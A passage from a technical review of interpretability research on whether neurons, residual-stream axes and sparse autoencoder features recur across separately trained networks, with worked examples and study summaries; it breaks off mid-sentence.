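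It is less clear that this confirms the theory's account of the shift. Under the theory, rarer patterns should get clean neurons later, but conversation makes up only 4% of the tokens, a third as much as code, and its score fell. Importance depends on more than frequency, and code may contain many specific patterns worth detecting cleanly. But this explanation is hard to test without a separate measure of importance.

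The categories are also coarse. "Mathematics" consists of a single collection of exercises, DM Mathematics, which makes up 3% of the tokens. Mathematical papers from research archives count as formal text. Some neurons in the mathematics category may therefore respond to the format of these exercises rather than to mathematics in general.

### The DINOv3 exception

The power law did not hold for one model family. When Dravid and colleagues repeated their vision experiment with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the number of matches did not rise steadily with model size. They suggest this is because DINOv3's training adds a constraint that ties some of the model's internal representations to those from an earlier stage of training.

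*DINOv3* (2025) added this constraint because, during long training runs, the model kept getting better at tasks that concern a whole picture but got worse at tasks that require an answer for each part of it. The vectors for individual patches of a picture had become inconsistent. The constraint, called Gram anchoring, compares every pair of patches and penalises the model if their similarities drift from those in an earlier checkpoint.

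It is unclear how this would disturb the neurons. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that Gram anchoring preserves the relations between patches while letting the vectors themselves change. Rotating all the vectors together would leave every similarity the same, so the constraint does not directly favour any set of axes, and any effect on individual neurons must be indirect. The paper also reports that the effects of anchoring differed between two sizes of vision transformer, which might help explain an uneven curve.

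DINOv3's smaller models are not independent of its largest one either. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), the developers trained a model with 7 billion parameters and then distilled it, which means they trained smaller models to imitate it. But DINOv2's developers also distilled its smaller models from a larger one, and DINOv2 follows the power law, so distillation alone is unlikely to explain why DINOv3 does not. Researchers could test whether Gram anchoring is the cause by training models of several sizes with and without it, keeping everything else the same, and counting the matches in each series.

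## Whether networks share their neuron axes or only the space they span

Two networks can hold the same information without having a single neuron in common. A layer's activations can be represented as points in a space with one axis for each neuron and one point for each input. If another network has the same arrangement of points but at a different angle to its axes, each of its neurons is a mixture of many neurons in the first. Khosla and Williams name two hypotheses about networks trained from different seeds. The convergent basis hypothesis is that they learn similar neurons, and the arbitrary basis hypothesis is that they learn the same subspace but their axes point in unrelated directions within it.

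Experiments so far give mixed evidence. The similarity measure CKA identified corresponding layers almost every time, even though researchers found few matching neurons in similar networks, which is consistent with arbitrary axes. The GPT-2 neurons with high excess correlation are evidence against arbitrary axes, since randomly rotating the other model's layers removed their close matches. CKA cannot distinguish shared axes from arbitrary ones because rotating a layer does not change its score.

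### Why ReLU favours its own axes

Suppose two neurons have pre-activations (1, −1). We can swap the two coordinates, or turn the whole plane by 90 degrees, and we can do either before or after ReLU:

| Operation | Operation first, then ReLU | ReLU first, then operation |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the coordinates | (−1, 1), then (0, 1) | (1, 0), then (0, 1) |
| Turn by 90 degrees | (1, 1), then (1, 1) | (1, 0), then (0, 1) |

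A ReLU sets negative values to zero, so it turns the inputs (1, −1) of two neurons into (1, 0). Swapping the two values gives (0, 1) whether the swap comes before or after the ReLU, so the order of the neurons makes no difference. Rotating them 90 degrees counterclockwise gives (1, 1) if the rotation comes before the ReLU and (0, 1) if it comes after, so the choice of axes does matter.

The rotation can also destroy information. ReLU leaves the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2) unchanged. Rotated by 90 degrees, they become (−1, 1) and (−2, 1), and ReLU maps both to (0, 1), so later layers can't tell them apart.

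*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this explanation with experiments on networks whose activation functions were altered to act along different axes from the usual ones. After training, the activations clustered around the new axes only, so the preferred directions depend on the axes along which the nonlinearity acts. Still, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. It also does not guarantee that two networks will line up the same features.

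### Good axes, but no unique set

Brown and colleagues tested whether a trained network could recover from a rotation of its pre-activations. They took a convolutional network that classified 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, applied a random rotation to the first layer's pre-activations, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They then rotated and froze the second layer, and so on through the network. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random weights. Rotating and freezing only one layer also did lasting damage, especially when that layer was deeper in the network.

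Some sets of axes are therefore much better than others. To find out whether there is only one good set, Brown and colleagues compared networks trained from different seeds. They matched the neurons one-to-one to make the pairs as similar as possible, then scored the similarity, with a score near 1 if the networks differ only in the order of their neurons. They expected infinitely wide networks to score perfectly, because the starting weights would in effect contain every possible neuron in fixed proportions, whatever the seed. But making a ResNet20 32 times as wide barely changed the score, which stayed well below 1.

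Two untrained networks scored higher than two trained ones, except at the smallest widths. Brown and colleagues consider this evidence against convergent neurons. It may also be that many untrained units are alike because they respond mostly to simple properties such as brightness, and that training makes units more specific and therefore harder to pair.

The same experiments weaken an argument for shared neurons based on merging networks. Researchers can reorder one network's neurons to match another's, average the two networks' weights, and often get a working network. This succeeds more often in wide networks, which might suggest that their neurons match better. Brown and colleagues found that averaging also works better in wide networks without reordering, and even when one network has random weights. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise in their weights, so a successful merge is poor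 evidence that the neurons correspond.

Agreement rose when networks had the same early layers. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second from a new random start. Sharing two blocks was enough to make the later neurons match significantly better, in both ConvNeXt models (a convolutional design) and vision transformers. Part of the disagreement between ordinary seeds may therefore come from more or less accidental differences in the early layers, which the later layers build on. Researchers who train their own models can easily get more comparable neurons by sharing frozen early blocks, but the networks are then no longer independent.

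### Matching as a transport problem

To compare the two hypotheses directly, Khosla and Williams needed a score that changes when one rotates a layer but not when one reorders it. It also had to work for layers of different widths. Their soft matching distance treats each neuron in one layer as a warehouse with goods to send and each neuron in the other as a warehouse that needs goods. If the layers have Nₓ and Nᵧ neurons, each sender has 1/Nₓ of the goods and each receiver needs 1/Nᵧ. The cost of sending goods from neuron i to neuron j is the squared distance between their lists of activations, xᵢ and yⱼ. If Pᵢⱼ is the amount sent, the distance is

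d(X, Y) = √(minimum over all valid plans P of Σ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

where the sum runs over every pair of neurons. A plan is valid if every sender empties its stock and every receiver gets exactly what it needs.

One can also find the plan with the highest average correlation. Suppose one layer has two neurons, the other has three, and their correlations are:

| | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
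| X2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

X1 and X2 each hold half of the total weight, and each Y neuron must receive a third. The best plan sends a third from X1 to Y1, a third from X2 to Y3, and the remaining sixth from each X neuron to Y2. The score is 0.9/3 + 0.6/6 + 0.5/6 + 0.8/3 = 0.75. Averaging the best match of each X neuron would give 0.85, because it would leave out Y2, which has no close counterpart. The soft matching score is also the same whichever layer one starts from.

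Khosla and Williams then rotated one network's layer a little at a time, from its own neurons to a random set of axes, and recomputed the score at each step. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, whereas the arbitrary basis hypothesis predicts no change, since any set of axes should do equally well. The decline appeared in both early and late convolutional layers, whether they compared two ResNet20s trained from different seeds, ResNet20 with VGG16, or networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes). They concluded that the networks converge on neurons that are more similar than expected by chance, though "obviously not identical".

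### How both results can hold

Brown and colleagues found no common basis, and Khosla and Williams found evidence for one, but they used different baselines. Brown and colleagues found that neurons match much less well across networks than they would if the networks differed only in neuron order. Khosla and Williams found that neurons match better than random mixtures of the same neurons do. Both results can hold, because a score can easily lie between the two baselines.

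An average correlation cannot show whether a few neurons have close matches in another network or every neuron matches slightly better than a random mixture would. Suppose 5% of a layer's neurons have a counterpart with a correlation of 0.9 and the rest reach only 0.3. The average is 0.33, far below 1. If a random rotation brings every neuron down to 0.3, the layer's own axes beat random ones by 0.03. The gap would be the same if every neuron had a correlation of 0.33 and none had a close match. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reuse explanations of neurons. Counts of closely matching neurons, such as the 1 to 5% in GPT-2 and Pythia, suggest that something like the first case is common in language models.

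### When a shared space forces shared neurons

A nonlinearity might also force networks that share a space to share their axes. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a theorem of this kind in *Contravariance Theory*. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns the pre-activations of one into those of the other without losing information. The layers are strongly aligned if each neuron has a counterpart whose pre-activation is the same up to scale. Roughly, if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a ReLU step, every neuron that makes a real difference to the next layer must have such a counterpart.

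The proof relies on the bend in ReLU. Suppose a neuron in network A computes ReLU(x − 1), so the next layer's input bends at x = 1. If a linear map turns A's next layer into B's, B must also have a bend at x = 1, because the map cannot remove it. Only a neuron whose pre-activation crosses zero at x = 1 can produce that bend. With many inputs, the bend lies along the surface where the neuron's pre-activation is zero, and two neurons with the same surface have proportional pre-activations.

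The theorem also gives a minimum for the share of neurons that match:

share of matched neurons ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of neurons in the layer, and m is the smallest number a network of this design needs to do the task equally well. If a layer has 3,072 neurons and the task needs at least 1,024, at least a third of the layer's neurons must match exactly. Harder tasks need more neurons, so they should produce more matches.

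This is an attractive explanation of why neurons recur at all, but if applied directly to GPT-2, it predicts too many matches, since only a few per cent of GPT-2's neurons have close counterparts. Real networks are never exactly aligned, and Yamins and Nayebi's version of the theorem for approximate alignment contains constants that have not been calculated. Nobody has measured m for a language model, but Yamins and Nayebi suspect that it is often a fair proportion of d, since larger models keep improving. If so, the low share of matches suggests that the networks are too far from linear alignment for us to learn much about them from the theorem.

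### Why the residual stream is different

In a transformer, the theorem applies to the neurons of the MLP blocks but not to the coordinates of the residual stream, because no nonlinearity acts on those coordinates one at a time. Apart from some details of normalisation, rotating the whole stream doesn't change what the model computes, provided the weights that read from it and write to it are rotated to match.

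Rotating the residual stream, together with the weights that read from and write to it, does not change the activations of MLP neurons. If the stream is (3, 1) and a neuron's input weights are (2, 0), their dot product is 6. After a 90-degree rotation, the stream is (−1, 3) and the weights are (0, 2), and the dot product is still 6. Two models could therefore have entirely different residual axes but identical neuron activations.

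Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence of shared axes in vision transformers. Yamins and Nayebi think this is because Kapoor's group tested the residual stream, while the shared axes are inside the blocks.

### Twelve language models

Even so, the residual axes are not completely arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models with 124 million to about 3 billion parameters, drawn from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, two of LLaMA-3.2, three of Mamba, and one each of Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Pythia. Mamba is a state-space model rather than a transformer, and it carries information along the text in a running summary. The researchers used the residual stream after each block of each model, not the activations of the MLP neurons.

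They ran 627 ordinary sentences through the models and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. They left out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special marker, because activations there were often orders of magnitude larger and had inflated the results. Averaging over a sentence probably hides coordinates that respond to single words.

To compute the matching score, the researchers paired each coordinate of the target model with the source model coordinate that correlated most strongly with it, positively or negatively, on 60% of the sentences. They then measured each pair's correlation on a separate 20% and averaged the results over all the target's coordinates. Using separate sentences guards against chance matches. Among 768 unrelated coordinates, the best match would typically reach a correlation of about 0.17 on the first set by luck, but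 close to zero on new sentences.

The researchers compared Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from another seed, scoring each pair in both directions and at four depths. The average correlation was 0.27 on the models' own axes (the native basis) and 0.25 after a random rotation of the source model. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and it was positive for all 12 pairs and almost the same at every depth. The two Pythia seeds matched better than any other pair, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their correlation by about as much as it did for the others.

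De Varda and colleagues also compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, using the activity of small regions of the language network as the target. They compared the models with several linguistic properties too, each represented by a label or rating for each sentence or word.

| Target | Native score minus rotated score | Positive for |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
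| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct categories (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
| Ratings of words by sense, such as sight or taste | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
| Ratings of words by emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

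The gaps are small, but they are probably not noise, because they appear for such different targets. The consistency between model pairs is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because every pair includes Pythia-160M and several of the other models are closely related.

To see how much better other axes could score, de Varda and colleagues trained a rotation of the source model to maximise the score, then tested it on the held-out sentences. This optimal rotation did far better than the native axes for other models and for linguistic properties, and somewhat better for brain responses. A single rotation for all the linguistic tasks did as well as a separate one for each, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.78. So most of what the models share lies in directions that are not their axes, and the researchers call the axes "partially canonical". They say the native axes come much closer to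 the optimum in convolutional image networks. They suggest that language requires more reuse of the same coordinates, but the lack of a nonlinearity in the residual stream could also explain some of the difference.

In every model, a linear readout trained to predict the linguistic properties also relied on fewer coordinates in the native basis than after random rotation. The researchers think this could reduce interference between features, but they did not test that.

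### The preference for axes grows during training

The architecture might favour certain axes from the start, or the preference might develop during training. De Varda and colleagues compared two seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 29 checkpoints. In untrained models, the native axes scored an average of 0.003 higher than random ones, which was not significantly different from zero. By the end of training, at step 143,000, the gap had grown to 0.014. It grew at every size, and the largest rise came after about 30,000 steps.

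In all but the smallest model size, the native, rotated and optimal scores peaked together between about steps 500 and 2,000, dropped, and then partly recovered. This resembles the early peak in matching MLP neurons that Dravid and colleagues found in two Pythia sizes. The residual stream's peak also appears in rotated coordinates, so it doesn't show that the networks shared more axes at that point, and the same may be true of the peak in MLP neurons.

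De Varda and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm is one source of the preference. Most language models are trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. On the first step, it moves every weight with a nonzero gradient (the slope of the loss) by the same amount, and the gradient determines only whether the weight goes up or down. If the gradient is (3, 1), Adam steps equally along both axes, about 27 degrees away from the gradient. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient is (3.16, 0), Adam steps straight along it. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in both cases. Adam's steps therefore depend on the choice of axes, even where the architecture has no preferred axes.

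This alone doesn't explain why two models should end up with similar axes. The researchers suggest that a residual coordinate may get most of its input from a few MLP neurons and so take on their tuning. If those neurons recur in another model, the coordinate could recur too. One could test this by checking whether the best-matched coordinates are the ones fed by recurring neurons.

### Does a random rotation separate two seeds?

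McCann (2026), an independent researcher, makes the bolder claim that the residual axes of two seeds have nothing in common. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* and the LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* argue that models with different seeds compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a uniformly random rotation. The evidence comes from a transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained to check brackets, and from nine seeds of Pythia-70M.

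McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary, on one seed and applied it to the others. In most layers of Pythia, it reconstructed their activations less accurately than predicting the average would have. McCann then used orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation that brought the two sets of activations closest together. After this rotation, the same autoencoder accounted for 85 to 99% of the variance.

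The recovery shows that the two residual streams have a similar shape. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) makes this less surprising by proving that if two models give similar dot products between inputs, a rotation can align them closely. A good reconstruction does not require the same features. In the tiny model, random noise with the right mean and covariance scored between 94 and 98%. When McCann compared how strongly individual dictionary entries fired in the two Pythia seeds, the average correlation rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, so the rotation explains an important part of the difference between seeds but leaves a good deal unexplained.

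The evidence that the rotation R is uniformly random is weaker than McCann suggests. One test measures how far R is from the identity matrix I, which leaves everything in place. For d coordinates,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 × (sum of the diagonal entries of R)

With 512 coordinates, a random rotation should be about 32.00 from the identity, and the average in Pythia was 31.99. This shows only that a coordinate in one model has no special relation to the coordinate with the same number in the other, because a random reordering of the coordinates, which typically leaves just one in place, would be 31.97 away. The second test found that R's eigenvalues, which describe the angles through which it turns, are spread around a circle like those of a random rotation. A random reordering would very probably pass this test too, because its eigenvalues are also spread almost evenly.

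A third check does distinguish the two. McCann searched for the reordering closest to R and found one at a distance of 29.6. The distance would be zero if R only reordered coordinates. The residual streams therefore differ in more than the order of their coordinates, but they could still share a few. If five of the 512 coordinates matched exactly, the distance would fall by only about 0.15. By standard formulas, a random rotation should be at least 29.8 from the nearest reordering, so the reported figure may be a slight sign of some shared axes. It could also reflect details of the search, such as whether it allowed coordinates to change sign.

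McCann's result is thus compatible with the small preference that de Varda and colleagues measured, which tests of the rotation as a whole could easily miss. The result comes from one researcher working on small models, and McCann asks for the most scrutiny of the claim that the rotation is uniformly random. McCann has not tested models above 10 billion parameters, and says that a pair of that size for which rotation failed to improve the reconstruction would refute the account. Even a uniformly random rotation of the residual stream would leave every MLP neuron's activations unchanged, so it would not be evidence against the recurring neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia.

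## Whether features from sparse autoencoders recur more reliably than neurons

Most neurons have no close counterpart in another model, but neurons may be the wrong thing to compare. Under superposition, two networks can represent the same features but mix them differently among their neurons. Many researchers hope that sparse autoencoders can undo this mixing, which would reveal matches that a comparison of neurons misses.

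### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a finished model. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, and then rebuilds x from them:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder weights eᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most of the fᵢ at zero. The standard version penalises the sum of the fᵢ. A newer version, TopK, keeps only the k largest. Researchers call the set of directions the dictionary, and each direction with its activation fᵢ a feature.

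In the earlier example, two neurons represent red, green and blue as three arrows, and pure green gives the neurons values of −0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder that has learned the arrows takes the dot product of these values with each arrow, which gives 1 for green and −0.5 for red and blue. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the green feature is active. An autoencoder for a second network can have a green feature that fires on the same inputs, even if that network's arrows are rotated.

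Researchers can test whether sparse autoencoder features recur by changing the random seed of either the language model or the autoencoder. Changing the model's seed tests whether two models learned the same things, while changing only the autoencoder's seed tests whether the method finds the same features in one model both times.

### Features in two different models

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained two one-layer transformers from different seeds, each with 512 MLP neurons, then trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on each. For every feature in one model, they found the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. Squaring these medians shows that the typical feature's best match accounts for about half of its variance,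 compared with about a fifth for the typical neuron.

The comparison favours the features, because each feature had eight times as many possible matches as each neuron. It also lacks the rotated baseline that Gurnee and colleagues later used. On the other hand, the features could differ because of the autoencoders as well as the models, a disadvantage the neurons don't have. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

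Features that fire on the same tokens can still affect the output differently. A feature for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 with its counterpart, but the correlation between their effects on the vocabulary was only 0.23. In the most extreme case, two features both fired on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE and predicted the full stop that follows it. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the vocabulary were negatively correlated. The full stop was the only token that both features strongly favoured, and their small effects on thousands of irrelevant tokens dominated the correlation.

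Bricken and colleagues therefore multiplied each feature's activation by its effect on the prediction of the token that actually came next. Features with similar activations usually had similar scores on this measure too, so they helped predict the same tokens.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared larger models that differed in more than their seeds, including Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. They asked whether features have similar relations to one another in both models, for example whether the features for two months are close together in each. Their procedure had three steps:

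1. Pair each feature with the feature in the other model whose activations correlate with it most strongly, over roughly 10,000 to 30,000 tokens.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several features share a partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.
3. Compare the directions of the remaining features with two measures that ignore rotation.

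The first measure, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the weighted sums of those dimensions that correlate best between the models, and averages the correlations. The second, representational similarity analysis (RSA), computes the distance between every pair of features within each model and correlates the two sets of distances.

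For a middle layer of each of the two Gemma-2 models, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. Groups of features with a common topic also scored well. In the two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Features for countries scored only 0.39 between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, which was not significantly above chance.

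These results are good evidence that the selected features have a similar arrangement in both models. They are weak evidence of how many individual features recur, because the researchers removed most of the pairs before scoring the rest. The small text sample also makes correlations between rare features unreliable. If two features each fire on just one token in the sample, and it is the same token, their correlation is almost perfect even if they respond to different things in other text. The filter on shared words would not catch such a pair.

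Similar features also appear in models with different architectures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders to compare transformers with Mamba models and found that most features were similar.

### Two autoencoders on the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model fixed. They trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the autoencoders' starting weights. Since both dictionaries then describe the same space, the researchers could compare directions without running any text. (Between models this would be meaningless, because their residual streams are rotated relative to each other.)

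They paired the features one-to-one by encoder weights and, separately, by dictionary directions. A feature counted as shared only if both methods gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. This standard is demanding, since in Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional space the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature.

Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each shared 42% of them in Pythia-160M, and two with about 131,000 features shared 30% in Llama 3.1 8B. The pairs fell into two fairly distinct groups, close matches and nearly unrelated directions, so these percentages do not depend much on the exact threshold for counting a feature as shared. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

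Some of the unshared features were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given a description of this feature, a language model was about 87% accurate at judging whether the feature was active on a passage, compared with 50% for guessing. The feature's assigned partner in the other autoencoder had a cosine of 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to something else. On average, though, features that recurred in more autoencoders were easier to explain.

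Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, and other researchers have found the same. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applied a similar test to tiny dictionaries, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries of several sizes. The matching rules differ somewhat between the studies, but the trend is clear:

| Source | Features in each autoencoder | Shared between seeds |
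|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 55% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3.1 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

Part of the reason may be that a larger dictionary splits broad features into narrower ones. In Bricken and colleagues' model, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Another training run could split base64 differently, and the number of possible splits grows with the number of pieces.

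### What this means for comparisons between models

Comparing autoencoder features between models requires a control in which the model stays the same and only the autoencoder changes. Suppose 60% of the features in one model have a counterpart in another. If retraining the autoencoder on the first model also recovers only 60% of its features, the autoencoders could account for every missing match, so the unmatched 40% would not show that the models differ.

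The median of 0.72 does not separate these two sources of difference, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that some of the poor matches might come from different splits. Their result is compatible with that of Paulo and Belrose, who also found that autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty match each other more closely than TopK autoencoders do. Bricken's group used the older penalty and a fairly small dictionary, so their autoencoders were probably among the more reproducible.

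A close match between features from two models is easier to interpret than the absence of one, because differences between the autoencoders are unlikely to produce a close match. But a feature that responds only to one common token could match between two models that are otherwise very different.

Autoencoder features probably recur across models more reliably than neurons, but the only direct comparison here used two very small transformers. A much better test would be to repeat the comparison in larger models, with equal numbers of features and neurons, a rotated baseline and a second autoencoder for each model.

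### Making autoencoder features consistent

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think the pessimism about autoencoders is excessive. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M and paired the features one-to-one. The average cosine was about 0.80, and five in six pairs had a cosine above 0.58. The 0.80 is not directly comparable with the 42%, because it is an average rather than a share above a threshold, and it ignores the encoder weights. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical result.

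Common features were much more consistent than rare ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest. Feature pairs with high cosine similarity also had similar explanations. A language model rated the similarity of the explanations at 8.3 out of 10 on average for the closest group of pairs and 1.7 for the most distant.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Autoencoders trained with the older penalty at similar sparsity had 81% stable features and only 0.3% unstable ones, but they reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of the variance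 instead of 89%. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Removing the unstable features from the reconstruction raised the prediction error much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their firing less often. This is reassuring for someone who wants to explain most of a model's behaviour, but less so for someone who wants a complete list of what the model represents, because prediction error averaged over ordinary text gives little weight to a rare feature, however important it might be when it fires.

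Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different autoencoders span much the same space, though their individual directions differ. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So the question of whether networks share axes or only the space they span also applies to part of the dictionary, even within a single model.

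An ordinary encoder estimates all the feature activations in one pass, and its errors affect the dictionary being learned. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, which takes more computation. In tests across four vision and language settings, their dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average for six kinds of autoencoder, and their activations were 35.9% more consistent.

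Two autoencoders can disagree even when both have found the true features. Song and colleagues created artificial data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders with room for 160. Each dictionary matched the true features well, with a score of 0.95, but the dictionaries matched one another at only 0.77 because each had filled its spare capacity differently. Conversely, very small dictionaries can agree from run to run because their features are too broad to be of much use.

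Comparing features by direction may also exaggerate their similarity, since two features can point the same way but fire on different inputs. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two image models by removing a feature and, separately, its match from another autoencoder, then comparing the effects on the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, so in the worst setting a matching direction was a poor guide to what a feature does. None passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the successes were not due to chance.

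### The case for neurons

Neurons avoid all of these problems within a single model. They need no second training run, and two research groups studying the same model will find the same neurons. They also leave nothing out, whereas an autoencoder's reconstruction always has some error, which may contain part of what the model is doing.

The usual objection is that a behaviour involves too many neurons for anyone to understand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest circuit that makes the model choose the right verb form, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". To score a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

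faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with nothing) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing)

Here "nothing" means the model with every unit set to its average. If the right verb leads by 4 logits in the full model, by 3.6 with the circuit alone, and by 0 with every unit averaged, the faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also averaged out the circuit itself, which should remove the lead if the circuit is complete.

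About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, about the same as the number of autoencoder features needed. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the output of the whole MLP block instead of the activations inside it. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. One would expect this if the neuron axes are special because of the nonlinearity, which acts on the activations and not on the output.

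The result also depended on the method used to find important units. With integrated gradients, a standard method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations while tracing each unit's influence. This undermines the assumption that neurons are useless as units of analysis. However, the main comparison used one published collection of autoencoders and short, simple sentences, so better autoencoders or harder tasks might change the result.

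The researchers also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and sorted the 23 with especially clear descriptions into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. Reducing the activation of a single neuron in the group for capitals made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions.

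Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found the same six groups in a different model, using a method related to sparse autoencoders. The agreement is striking, although Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for when they selected the 23 neurons by hand. The agreement is also between groups with the same role, not between individual neurons.

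## Whether an explanation of a neuron carries over to another model

Researchers usually record what a neuron does as a short label, such as "years" or "medical text". Whether that label also fits the neuron's counterpart in another model depends on how well it described the first neuron, how closely the two neurons match, and what the person who wrote it meant.

### Four meanings of a label

Someone who labels a neuron "years" could mean any of four things:

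- The passages that activate the neuron most strongly all contain years.
- The neuron fires on years and on little else, whether strongly or weakly.
- The model uses the neuron to deal with years, for example to work out which year comes next.
- The neuron will also fire on years in kinds of text that nobody has tried, such as server logs.

A high correlation on a large body of text mostly shows that two neurons share their strong activations, because these contribute most to the calculation. Suppose both neurons have an activation of 10 on the same 0.1% of tokens, all of them years, and each has an activation of 1 on a different 1% of tokens. Their correlation is 0.91, even though ten out of every eleven tokens that activate one neuron do not activate the other. The explanation "fires on years and little else" could be wrong for both neurons in different ways.

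A neuron's few strongest examples have little effect on its correlation with another neuron. Researchers often label a neuron from its top 20 passages, whereas Dravid and colleagues used 10 million tokens for matching. If one of the neurons above also had an activation of 30 on 20 tokens where the other did not activate, the correlation would fall by less than 0.01, but a researcher who looked only at the top 20 passages would give the two neurons unrelated labels.

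Neurons with similar activations can also have different effects downstream. Bricken and colleagues found two closely matched features for Arabic script that affected the vocabulary differently. Neurons that correlate on books and web pages also may not correlate on server logs, especially if only one of the two models was trained on server logs.

### How much accuracy survives a match

There is a simple limit on how much worse an explanation can fit the second neuron than the first. To calculate it, we need to turn the explanation into a predicted activation for every token. For a yes-or-no label, the prediction can be 1 where the label applies and 0 elsewhere. Let r be the correlation of these predictions with neuron A, and p the correlation of A with its counterpart, B. The correlation of the predictions with B then lies between

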